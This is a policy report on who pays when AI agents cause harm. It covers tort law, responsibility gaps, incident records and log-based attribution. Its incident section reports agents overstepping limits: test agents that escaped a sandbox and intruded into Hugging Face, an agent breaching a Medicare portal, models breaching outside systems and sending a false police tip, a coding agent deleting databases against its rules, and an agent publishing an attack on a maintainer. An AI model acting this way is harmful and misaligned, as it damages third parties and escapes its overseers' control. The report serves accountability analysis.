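# Liability gaps for harm by AI agents, and whether agents should be limited until someone can answer for them

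## What a liability gap is and how an AI agent can open one

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions in the world, such as sending messages, buying goods, deleting files or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. When an agent causes damage, someone bears the cost. In most legal systems, an injured person can recover their losses from whoever is legally responsible, and insurance often pays. A liability gap exists when the victim can't recover the loss from anyone, either because no one is liable or because the liable party has vanished or has no money.

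*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, uses "liability gap" more narrowly to mean harm for which no person or company is liable. That definition excludes cases where the victim wins in court but the defendant has no money to pay. This report uses the wider definition, which includes those cases, because a trader whose stock has rotted loses as much either way.

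### Agents and the companies behind them

Most agents now in commercial use run on a large language model, a type of AI that produces text in response to instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes how such an agent works in a loop. The model plans a step towards its goal, then surrounding software carries out the step and feeds the outcome back to the model, which plans again. The loop lets the agent change its plan when something fails, but it also means nobody wrote down the agent's sequence of actions in advance.

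Several companies usually help build and run an agent. The developer trains the model, the integrator builds an agent product on it by adding tools and permissions, and the deployer puts the agent to work. A user, who may be the deployer or one of its customers, gives the agent instructions. A third party injured by the agent may have dealt with none of them. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, found that most rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, often with other companies' software layered on top. It concluded that "no single entity bears clear responsibility" in that chain.

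A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents, often run by different organisations, whose actions affect one another. Reid and colleagues sort these systems by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. When agents from two organisations interact, the interaction itself can cause a failure that neither organisation's controls cover, even if each has tested its own agent thoroughly.

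### How a loss moves from the victim to someone else

Without liability law, whoever suffers a loss bears it. The usual way to shift that loss to someone else is tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured party claim compensation from a wrongdoer without having a contract with them. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and tort law, breaks a claim into three steps: identify a harm, show that a particular actor was responsible for it, and prove that reasonable care could have prevented it. These are the steps of a negligence claim. Strict liability removes the third step, so the defendant pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's.

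Whichever liability rule applies, the defendant has to be a human being or an organisation. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it has no assets to pay damages with.

Liability insurance pays damages for which the policyholder is legally liable, up to a limit and subject to exclusions. If the victim has insured the damaged property, the victim's own insurer covers the loss and can usually pursue the wrongdoer. Under the British scheme for self-driving cars, as Interface describes it, the insurer compensates the injured person promptly and then recovers the money from the manufacturer or software developer, so the victim does not wait while the companies argue.

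### An invented example: the cold store

In an invented case, a logistics firm has $40m in assets and a $10m liability policy. It deploys a dispatch agent to schedule its lorries. An integrator built the agent on a developer's model. The dispatch agent exchanges instructions with an agent run by a port. One agent reports changes to collection times, the other responds with changes to power use, and after a few more messages the two have shut down a cold store. Neither agent's instructions would have caused the shutdown alone. The shutdown spoils $100m worth of other people's goods.

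Suppose a court holds the firm alone liable for everything. The policy pays $10m and the firm's assets raise $40m. The remaining $50m is the uncovered loss, meaning the damage left after the liable parties' assets and insurance run out. If the policy excludes harm by AI, the uncovered loss is $60m. These figures assume that no bank has a prior claim on the firm's assets and that there are no legal costs. Either would reduce what the owners of the goods recover.

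### Four points at which the victim goes unpaid

The first obstacle to recovery can be that the owners of the goods cannot find anyone to sue. Attribution means establishing which agent, and which person or organisation behind it, caused an outcome. Interface points out that people do not always know they are dealing with an agent, let alone whose agent it is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the questions a court must be able to answer about every act of an agent, starting with who it acted for, and argues that existing technical protocols provide none of the answers at the speed agents work. Some agents may have no owner left to find. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. They draw a comparison with maritime law, which lets a court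 arrest and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach.

Attribution is harder when agents act as a group, because there may be no single agent that is fully responsible for what the group did. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) offers company law as a precedent. A claimant can sue a firm as one legal person without working out which employee was to blame. If a dispatch agent and a port agent happen to meet and cause harm together, there is not yet a single defendant of this kind to sue.

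A gap can also open when everybody knows whose agent caused the harm, but the firm took reasonable care. The Law Commission discusses a household robot that injures an infant after its makers had tested it rigorously and followed every applicable standard. If they took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty of care, and a negligence claim fails. The makers' wealth then makes no difference, and neither does their liability insurance, which pays only if they are liable.

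Sources disagree about how often this will happen. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. On this view, proving what an AI system caused is difficult in much the same way as proving what a doctor's mistake caused, which courts have managed to do. The Law Gazette reported similar views from Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of a 2026 statement of English law on AI harms. He acknowledged questions about harm from reasonable deployment and about proof of causation, but thought the gap more theoretical than real because courts have found ways to resolve hard cases such as those involving asbestos-related cancer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the adequacy of existing liability law as an open question. Few cases have reached the courts,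 so the optimistic view rests mostly on analogy so far. The Law Commission cautions that people and companies already cause some harm for which nobody is liable, and that a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purposes of liability.

Herbosch and Lavy both ask whether a court could find somebody liable, but a liable defendant may still be unable to pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The logistics firm is partly judgment-proof, since it has only $50m to meet a $100m claim. How much the victim collects can depend heavily on which defendant has the money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, give the example of a $100,000 injury in which one defendant bears 98% of the fault, a much richer one bears 1%, and the victim bears the other 1%. If each defendant owes only its own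 share and the poorer one has nothing, the victim collects $1,000.

The developer of an agent's underlying model may be the richest company in the supply chain and also the hardest to hold liable. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the English statement concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain.

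Insurance could make up the shortfall if insurers offer it. A risk is uninsurable when insurers will not cover it at a price buyers would pay, usually because the losses are too large, too closely linked or too hard to estimate. If most agents run on a few families of models, one flaw could bring claims from many policyholders at once. Legal uncertainty can also make cover harder to get, the Law Commission notes, and without cover, injured people may go without help or need it at public expense. The lack of insurance matters to victims when the deployer cannot pay for the harm itself, as a deployer with a billion dollars in the bank could. In the cold-store case, the deployer's assets are too small, and the lack of insurance raises the uncovered loss from $50m to $60m.

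The table shows what each failure costs the owners of the goods, assuming they have no insurance and no claim against the port, the integrator or the developer.

| Where recovery fails | Owners' loss, out of $100m | Remedy aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace the agent to a person or organisation | $100m | Records and identifiers that tie each agent to somebody |
| The firm is known but broke no rule | $100m | Liability that does not depend on carelessness, or a compensation fund |
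| The firm is liable and its policy pays, but the money runs out | $50m | Proof of ability to pay, or another liable party with more money |
| The firm is liable and no insurer covers the agent | $60m | A public backstop, or an agent that can do less damage |

These remedies are poor substitutes for one another. Perfect records of every message between the two agents would not add to the firm's $50m. Strict liability would cut the owners' loss only from $100m to $50m. A legal duty to prove ability to pay, by showing insurance, a bond or assets before starting a risky activity, could secure the whole $100m, but a bond that covers only legal liability pays nothing if no one is liable. And a duty to buy insurance is in effect a ban if no insurer will sell it. Anyone settling such a case or writing rules for it therefore has to check all four points, roughly in that order, because the money available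 matters only if someone is liable to pay it.

### The gap in blame

Whether anyone deserves blame for a harm does not determine whether the victim is compensated. Philosophers have written mostly about blame, and they use the term "responsibility gap" for harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for, regardless of who pays for it.

The term goes back to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from a condition most people accept, that a person is responsible for an outcome only if he knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do about them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, and responsibility passes with it. This transfer breaks down when a machine learns while in use. In one of Matthias's examples, a Mars vehicle learns from its own camera images which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into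 a hole. The operator didn't command it to, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap. He also remarked in a footnote that taxation and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, so victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame.

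*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, since neither the developer nor even the user who wrote the prompt can predict what the agent will do. But someone who releases a system knowing that it is unpredictable does know something relevant. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) accordingly holds that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour.

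They also argue that "responsibility" covers several things, and that AI can open a different gap in each. A culpability gap arises when people cause harm but all have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented it. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to others what they did and why, as when doctors rely on a diagnostic system they cannot interpret. Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their decisions to citizens, and it suffers when software engineers and outside contractors make the real choices. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, and it goes missing when designers, managers or users don't know they have that duty, or lack the means or motivation to carry it out. This last gap may have mattered most in the cold-store case, since perhaps nobody at the firm or the port thought it was their job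 to ask what the two agents might do together.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), however, calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, concerning knowledge and control. For compensation, the culpability gap matters most, because negligence law makes payment depend on fault. If everyone has a good excuse, the victim may get nothing. Strict liability removes the fault requirement, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that settling "who pays" does not settle "who is responsible", and that a company that can easily afford the damages may have little reason to change its behavior.

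Misplaced blame can also cost victims money. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, and 36% of them assigned some of it to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, some of that blame moved to the victim or the person using the system. Many American courts reduce a victim's award in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, so any blame moved to the victim lowers the award.

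## Agent incidents in 2025 and 2026 and who bore the loss

The best-documented agent incidents so far date from 2026, and most involve agents that AI companies were testing rather than products used by customers such as the logistics firm in the cold-store example. Published accounts of these incidents record no payment to any victim, and the people and organisations harmed have borne the losses themselves.

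### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share open-source AI models. OpenAI's technical report describes routine tests of the hacking skills of two models, one of them an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. OpenAI calls the intrusion an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test problems.

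*AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its systems, but a claim for damages needs a sum of money. The number of agents is also uncertain. Cross puts it at 1,200 or more, while the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* refers to hundreds. OpenAI also found that the agents had used other third parties' credentials, so there may be more claimants.

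The intruder was at first an unidentified "attacker" (SC Media UK, *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*). OpenAI says it detected and investigated the unexpected behaviour. So OpenAI supplied much of the evidence that it had caused the damage.

The dates could matter in a negligence claim, because a court would want to know whether OpenAI should have noticed the activity sooner. According to OpenAI's report, the first unexpected communication between its agents occurred in May, and Cross reports that agents were probing Hugging Face from 13 May, two months before the main intrusion. OpenAI also concedes in the report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It can reply that it runs such tests to make its models safer, and that a test with every safeguard switched on would not measure the danger.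 A judge could accept both points and still hold that a more dangerous test requires stronger containment.

No payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face is on record. The response so far has been mostly political. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and chaired a hearing on 30 September about attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, and that the company said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. Hawley also announced a bill on liability. Such an inquiry can uncover facts that a claimant might later use, but it can't award Hugging Face anything.

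### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case shows more clearly how long a victim can go without knowing about an incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

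OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the notice to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident four days later.

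Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government's own handling added nine days, and a victim's ability to act on a warning depends partly on having someone to read it.

The direct damage seems small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government confirmed the agent accessed non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

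Services Australia still had to investigate, repair and harden its systems, with analysts working overnight. The public paid for that through the agency's budget, and no reimbursement from OpenAI is on record. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and the breach has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027, but none of this is a claim for compensation. The loss was mainly staff time, so a lawsuit against a foreign company might cost more than it recovered.

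### Anthropic's tests and a false tip to the police

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

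A misconfigured test is a familiar kind of human error, so these cases could be easier for a claimant than the philosophers' examples of machines nobody could have predicted. A court could ask whether a careful company would have checked the connection before starting a hacking test, without having to decide whether anybody could foresee the model's exact behaviour. The malicious package is a harder case, because people who download software from a public repository may never learn where a later fault came from. No payment to any of the affected organisations is on record.

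Anthropic later disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October by telling AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. A false report wastes police time and could put an innocent person under investigation. Neither kind of harm has an obvious monetary value, and again there is no compensation on record.

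The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet nobody would be liable under existing law. His concern is with crimes that require intent. The main US hacking law requires it, and intent is hard to prove when an agent acted on its own. At Hawley's hearing, another law professor, Paul Ohm, argued that consumer protection law and state tort law could already hold AI companies accountable, though he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. A company could therefore escape prosecution for an agent's conduct and still owe damages.

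### A deleted database and an agent without a known owner

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The backups were also lost, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old. Salangsang (2026) describes the incident in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, relying on the founder's public account. No attacker was involved. The agent had used an access token with too many permissions, and it afterwards wrote an admission that it had broken its safety rules.

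The source of the harm was clear, and PocketOS, the victim, disclosed the incident itself. PocketOS was also the deployer, so to recover its loss it would need a claim against a supplier or an insurance policy that covered the event. A supplier could cite the token's excessive permissions and argue that someone else was at fault. Salangsang, a company co-founder, notes in an opinion piece that cyber policies tend to be written on the assumption of an unauthorised intruder, and an agent with valid credentials isn't one. Published accounts record no payment to PocketOS. If its customers lost data or business, they would be in the same position as the owners of the goods in the cold store, and PocketOS would be the party to sue.

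In February 2026, by the maintainer's account, an AI agent published an article attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library that volunteers help maintain, after he rejected code it had submitted. He knew which agent had acted but couldn't tell who was running it, so he had no one to name as a defendant even if he had a strong defamation claim. The harm was to his reputation and his time, and no claim or payment is on record.

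### Where recovery would fail

The table compares the cases on the four points where a victim can go unpaid: tracing the agent, finding somebody liable, finding enough money, and finding insurance.

| Case | Loss and who bore it | How the source came to light | Payment on record | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its systems | OpenAI investigated its own agents | None | Liability |
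| Medicare portal | Services Australia investigated and repaired its systems | OpenAI's review, with notice after 83 days | None | Tracing, then liability |
| Anthropic's test intrusions | Outside organisations had their systems breached | Anthropic disclosed them | None | Liability |
| False police tip | Police received a false report | Anthropic disclosed it | None | Liability |
| PocketOS | PocketOS lost databases and backups | The founder described it publicly | None | Insurance |
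| Matplotlib maintainer | The maintainer suffered a public attack | The maintainer could not identify the owner | None | Tracing |

The Medicare breach is listed under tracing even though it is now known whose agent it was. According to the published timeline, Services Australia began looking into the portal only after OpenAI emailed it. Without that email, the agency might still be unaware of the breach.

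None of the six cases involved a defendant running out of money. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the best-funded companies in the industry, and the known losses are small relative to their resources. But these cases don't show that judgment-proof defendants are rare, because detailed public reports are much less likely to come from a mid-sized deployer such as the logistics firm. Large developers run enormous numbers of agents, have security teams that can search the logs, and attract reporters.

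The lack of known payments is weak evidence that the law would refuse them. OpenAI or Anthropic may have settled with someone privately, victims with small losses may have decided not to claim, and the cases are only a few months old. In the meantime, victims have had to pay for the repairs themselves.

### The study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

Larger collections of cases show a different pattern of AI harm. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) and copyright suits were the most common. Businesses that deploy AI, the clients insurance brokers care most about, rarely appeared.

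Collections like this include only incidents that somebody has put on record, usually in the press or in a court file. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, gathers news coverage and merges reports of the same event into one entry. According to TIME, Daniel Atherton, who works on the database, warns that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. He adds that rising numbers partly reflect greater media interest in AI. Synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud made up the largest category in the database's February to April roundup (AI Incident Database, 2026), which fits the prominence of deepfakes in the larger study.

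Those leading categories help explain why deployers are scarce. Copyright suits usually concern the material used to train a model, so the natural defendant is the developer. In a deepfake fraud, the party using the AI is the fraudster, who may never be identified. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, records a deployer as "unknown" when the coverage gives only a category, such as "scammers", and as "described" when it refers to a particular organisation without naming it, such as a US regional bank. Developers can be missing too, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

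Businesses also have good reasons not to disclose AI failures. According to the AI Incident Database, companies are often best placed to document these failures because they have the engineers and know the context, but a record of harm can help someone sue them. The database cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand other lawsuits waiting on the outcome. After that verdict, company lawyers are unlikely to recommend sending incident reports to a public database.

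Even when companies report AI losses, those losses may be hard to identify in insurance records. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI ranks second among business risks in Allianz's annual survey but is outside the top 20 in its claims data. Allianz says AI losses are often recorded as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and that staff may use AI tools without approval or documentation. Allianz has built a centre for AI claims and has some interest in the risk looking large. Still, its account fits the PocketOS case, which a claims handler could easily file as ordinary data loss.

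Court records leave out other kinds of harm. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared US federal court opinions on AI with recorded incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 261 incidents (26%), but this category had no clear counterpart among the categories of court opinion. Intellectual property accounted for almost 29% of the opinions and had almost no parallel among the incidents. Cases where an agent deletes data or shuts down a cold store are system failures, which courts have hardly addressed. The mismatch partly reflects different labels, and a dispute produces a written opinion only if it gets far enough in court.

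Lawsuit totals depend heavily on definitions. The study covered 249 suits, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) counted 173 filed from 2023 to 2025, after narrowing 411 separate AI cases in a George Washington University database to the 217 that involved generative AI or similar technology. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* gives a total of more than 700 generative-AI lawsuits in the US between 2020 and 2025, of which only 11% were copyright claims. The prominence of copyright in the study of 249 suits may therefore be partly due to how it selected cases. If an insurer based its prices on any one of these totals, they would reflect the choice of definition as much as the rate of harm.

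### Harm missing from the record

Agent misbehaviour is much more common than known loss. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Those could include both incidents that someone checked and found harmless and incidents that harmed an outsider who never connected the damage with an agent.

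AI companies themselves disclosed many of the cases that became public. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a series of announcements in which they shared examples of their own technology misbehaving. A company that searches its logs and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches. The number of disclosures therefore can't be used to rank companies by safety or to tell how often agents harm people without anyone noticing.

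The incident counts also don't show whether agents are becoming more dangerous. Trout and colleagues estimate that recorded incidents with advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% over the period. But their index has only three annual data points, and it mixes real harms with lawsuits, banned accounts and removed content. Trout and colleagues also say that the true rate of failure inside businesses is unknown, because companies have reputational reasons not to disclose failures.

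The cold-store loss could easily be missing from all of these counts. The owners of the goods would see a refrigeration failure and $100m of spoiled stock. If they had property insurance, their insurers might pay and record an equipment breakdown. The logistics firm's files would contain ordinary-looking messages about collection times, and the port's files would contain the replies. Unless someone compared the two sets of messages, no journalist would have a story about AI agents, and the owners would have no reason to sue the logistics firm.

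## Tracing the harm to an agent and its operator

To claim compensation, the owners of the goods in the cold store need to show that an agent stopped the refrigeration and whose agent it was. Their investigator has to preserve the logs, reconstruct the sequence of actions, test which action stopped the refrigeration, and link the agent to a person or organisation. Preserving the logs comes first because companies overwrite them and every later step depends on them.

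### Preserving the logs

A log is software's record of its own activity. Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, its messages to other agents, its intermediate outputs and the context it was working from. They also recommend logging how an agent interpreted each message, since an agent can receive correct information and misread it.

These records are rarely in one place. The deployer usually holds the agent's messages and commands, the integrator may hold logs from the surrounding software, and the developer may have kept the requests sent to its model. Any other organisation whose agent took part has its own records. The investigator should write to all of them at once and also ask them to keep the exact version and settings of the model, because a later test may require running the agent again.

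A full set of logs can still be poor evidence. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that companies built their agent logs for debugging. Such logs do not establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in or whether any are missing, and a defendant facing a large claim will dispute all three. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) adds that a log may hold enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether it was appropriate. Judging that requires knowing what information was available, which thresholds applied and whether a human could have stepped in. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no experiment, but the distinction matters for a negligence claim, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care.

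Tamper-evident logs deal with disputed entries. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. At regular intervals, the record-keeper computes a short digital fingerprint of that period's messages, combines it with the previous fingerprint, and gives copies to the other parties. If someone later alters an old message, the fingerprints no longer match. However, as Reid and colleagues note, a signature commits the signer to the accuracy of the record but does not prove that the recorded action took place.

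### Rebuilding the sequence of actions

The investigator next links the log entries to show what each agent received, did and passed on. If one organisation runs all the agents, this is usually possible, though it may be slow. If several organisations run them, each organisation's log covers only its own systems. The logs may label the same message differently, and after a large loss the organisations have little reason to show each other their records.

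Reid and colleagues propose a shared system in which each participant contributes signed records of its own agents' actions, with common identifiers so that the records can be joined. The participants have to agree to this before anything goes wrong, for example as a condition of using a marketplace. Even then, agents built with Microsoft, Amazon and Google tools may follow different identity standards, and no institution is yet responsible for making those standards work together. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to demand shared records.

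Better records solve only part of the problem. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cases: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there is no decisive step because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions. They call the last kind diffuse causation, and conclude that investigators can attribute the harm only to the participating agents together. Courts have rules for dividing liability among several contributors, and for some cases in which the culprit remains unknown.

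### Finding the action that made the difference

The mistake that caused a harm often came before the system's last action. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent correctly retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent overlooked a film while comparing two lists at step 16, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. Researchers call the mistake at step 16 the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition resembles the legal test of whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. An investigator also has to distinguish introducing an error from passing it on, and to set aside errors that an agent later corrected, as *CoLFA* (2026) instructs its model to do.

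*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first standard test of automated tracing. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, according to *FALAT* (2026). Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and a method must identify both from the log. The best methods in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

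Deng and colleagues have since done much better. Their method maps which steps used information from earlier steps, traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and then uses a language model to select the decisive error. The table compares it with a simpler method that gives the same model, GLM-5.2, the whole log at once.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
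|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 184 runs | GLM-5.2 reading the whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, 184 runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | GLM-5.2 reading the whole log | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

(The agent scores for Who&When Pro cover only the 89 runs from multi-agent systems.)

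The higher scores on the newer benchmark should be discounted somewhat. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the makers of Who&When Pro injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. Every run therefore has a known decisive error, which a real accident may not have. *BLADE* (2026) removed data from the benchmark that revealed where the errors had been injected, since no real log would contain such clues. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that attribution is also typically more ambiguous in longer logs, because the decisive error is further from its visible effects.

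A method that identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the original cases can help an investigator decide where to look first, but it would be weak evidence on its own. The claimant may not always need to identify the exact agent. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a follow-up investigation found that about 700 agents had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. All of them were OpenAI's, so a claim against OpenAI would not depend on which agent did what.

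### Rerunning the incident from signed records

The benchmark methods infer from a log what would have happened if one step had been different, whereas Du and Chen's system, Audita, reruns the incident to check. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, then reruns the incident without each remaining command to see whether the harm still occurs.

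Audita scores each cause by counting the messages that have to change to avert the harm, adding any that have to be held fixed for the test, and dividing 1 by the total. If removing one command is enough, the score is 1. If two commands were each sufficient to cause the harm, both have to be removed, and each scores ½. The scores measure how much each cause mattered and need not add up to one, so a court can't use them directly to divide damages. Audita then checks whether each agent breached a duty that somebody had registered for it in advance. This check is separate from the causal test, so an agent may be found to be a cause of the harm but not at fault, or at fault but not a cause.

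Du and Chen call the audits certified because they use only messages that pass verification and report only causes that a rerun confirms. Their guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly, with the same model, settings and environment.
- All influence between the agents passes through the recorded channel.
- Nobody has stolen a signing key.

The first assumption is a serious obstacle, because most commercial agents use models that run on the developer's servers and don't behave the same way each time. For these agents, Audita can report only how much the risk of harm falls across reruns.

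Du and Chen first tested Audita on groups of agents solving school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers and a verifier. They generated three sets of 480 cases, some with deliberately injected faults. The version of Audita that never sees the correct answers had an average error of 0.159 in assigning responsibility, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.223 for the best alternative, a game theory method that averages each participant's contribution.

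The second test used a simulated robot facility, with accident patterns drawn from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors across the five main patterns. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it named nobody, while the language-model judges always named someone, even though the prompt allowed "none" as an answer. In another test, forged log entries framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts when the log was unsigned, but did not change the verdict when it was signed.

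The perfect score shows only that the software computes what Du and Chen intended, because they defined the correct answers with the same theory of causation that Audita applies. A court might define responsibility differently. Changing only the registered duties reversed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel, Audita could no longer detect some of the responsibility, but it did not assign any blame wrongly as a result. On the 184 Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version found the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the language-model judges. There are no results yet from physical robots or commercial systems.

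For an investigator, the practical lesson is that the advantage comes from records and access that somebody has to arrange before the accident.

### Linking the agent to a person or organisation

An investigator who has found the agent still has to find a person or company to hold liable. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own persistent identifier, tied to a named owner. Identifying only the product would not help much, since thousands of customers may be running it.

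A company may struggle to tell which of its employees an agent was acting for, because several people share the account through which the agent acts or because the agent serves many users without recording whose task it was performing. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards already exist to fix these problems. Even when the employee is hard to identify, a victim outside the company can often still sue the company.

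A delegation record shows what the agent had permission to do. Whoever grants the permission signs a statement naming the agent, its permitted actions, any spending limit and an expiry date. If the agent hands part of the task to another agent, the second agent should receive narrower permissions in a new record that refers to the original one. An investigator can then follow the records from the harmful act to whoever first authorised the work.

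These records have to stay current. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A signed history would show both the change and the agent's failure to check again, but it would not settle whether the buyer or the seller should bear the loss.

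### Agents with no registered owner

Companies and managed marketplaces can issue identifiers to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers may have nobody to issue them. Reid and colleagues compare the problem with website security, where a free certificate service called Let's Encrypt made secure connections nearly universal. No such service exists for agents. A compromised identifier is also hard to withdraw without a central body that can warn everyone who might rely on it.

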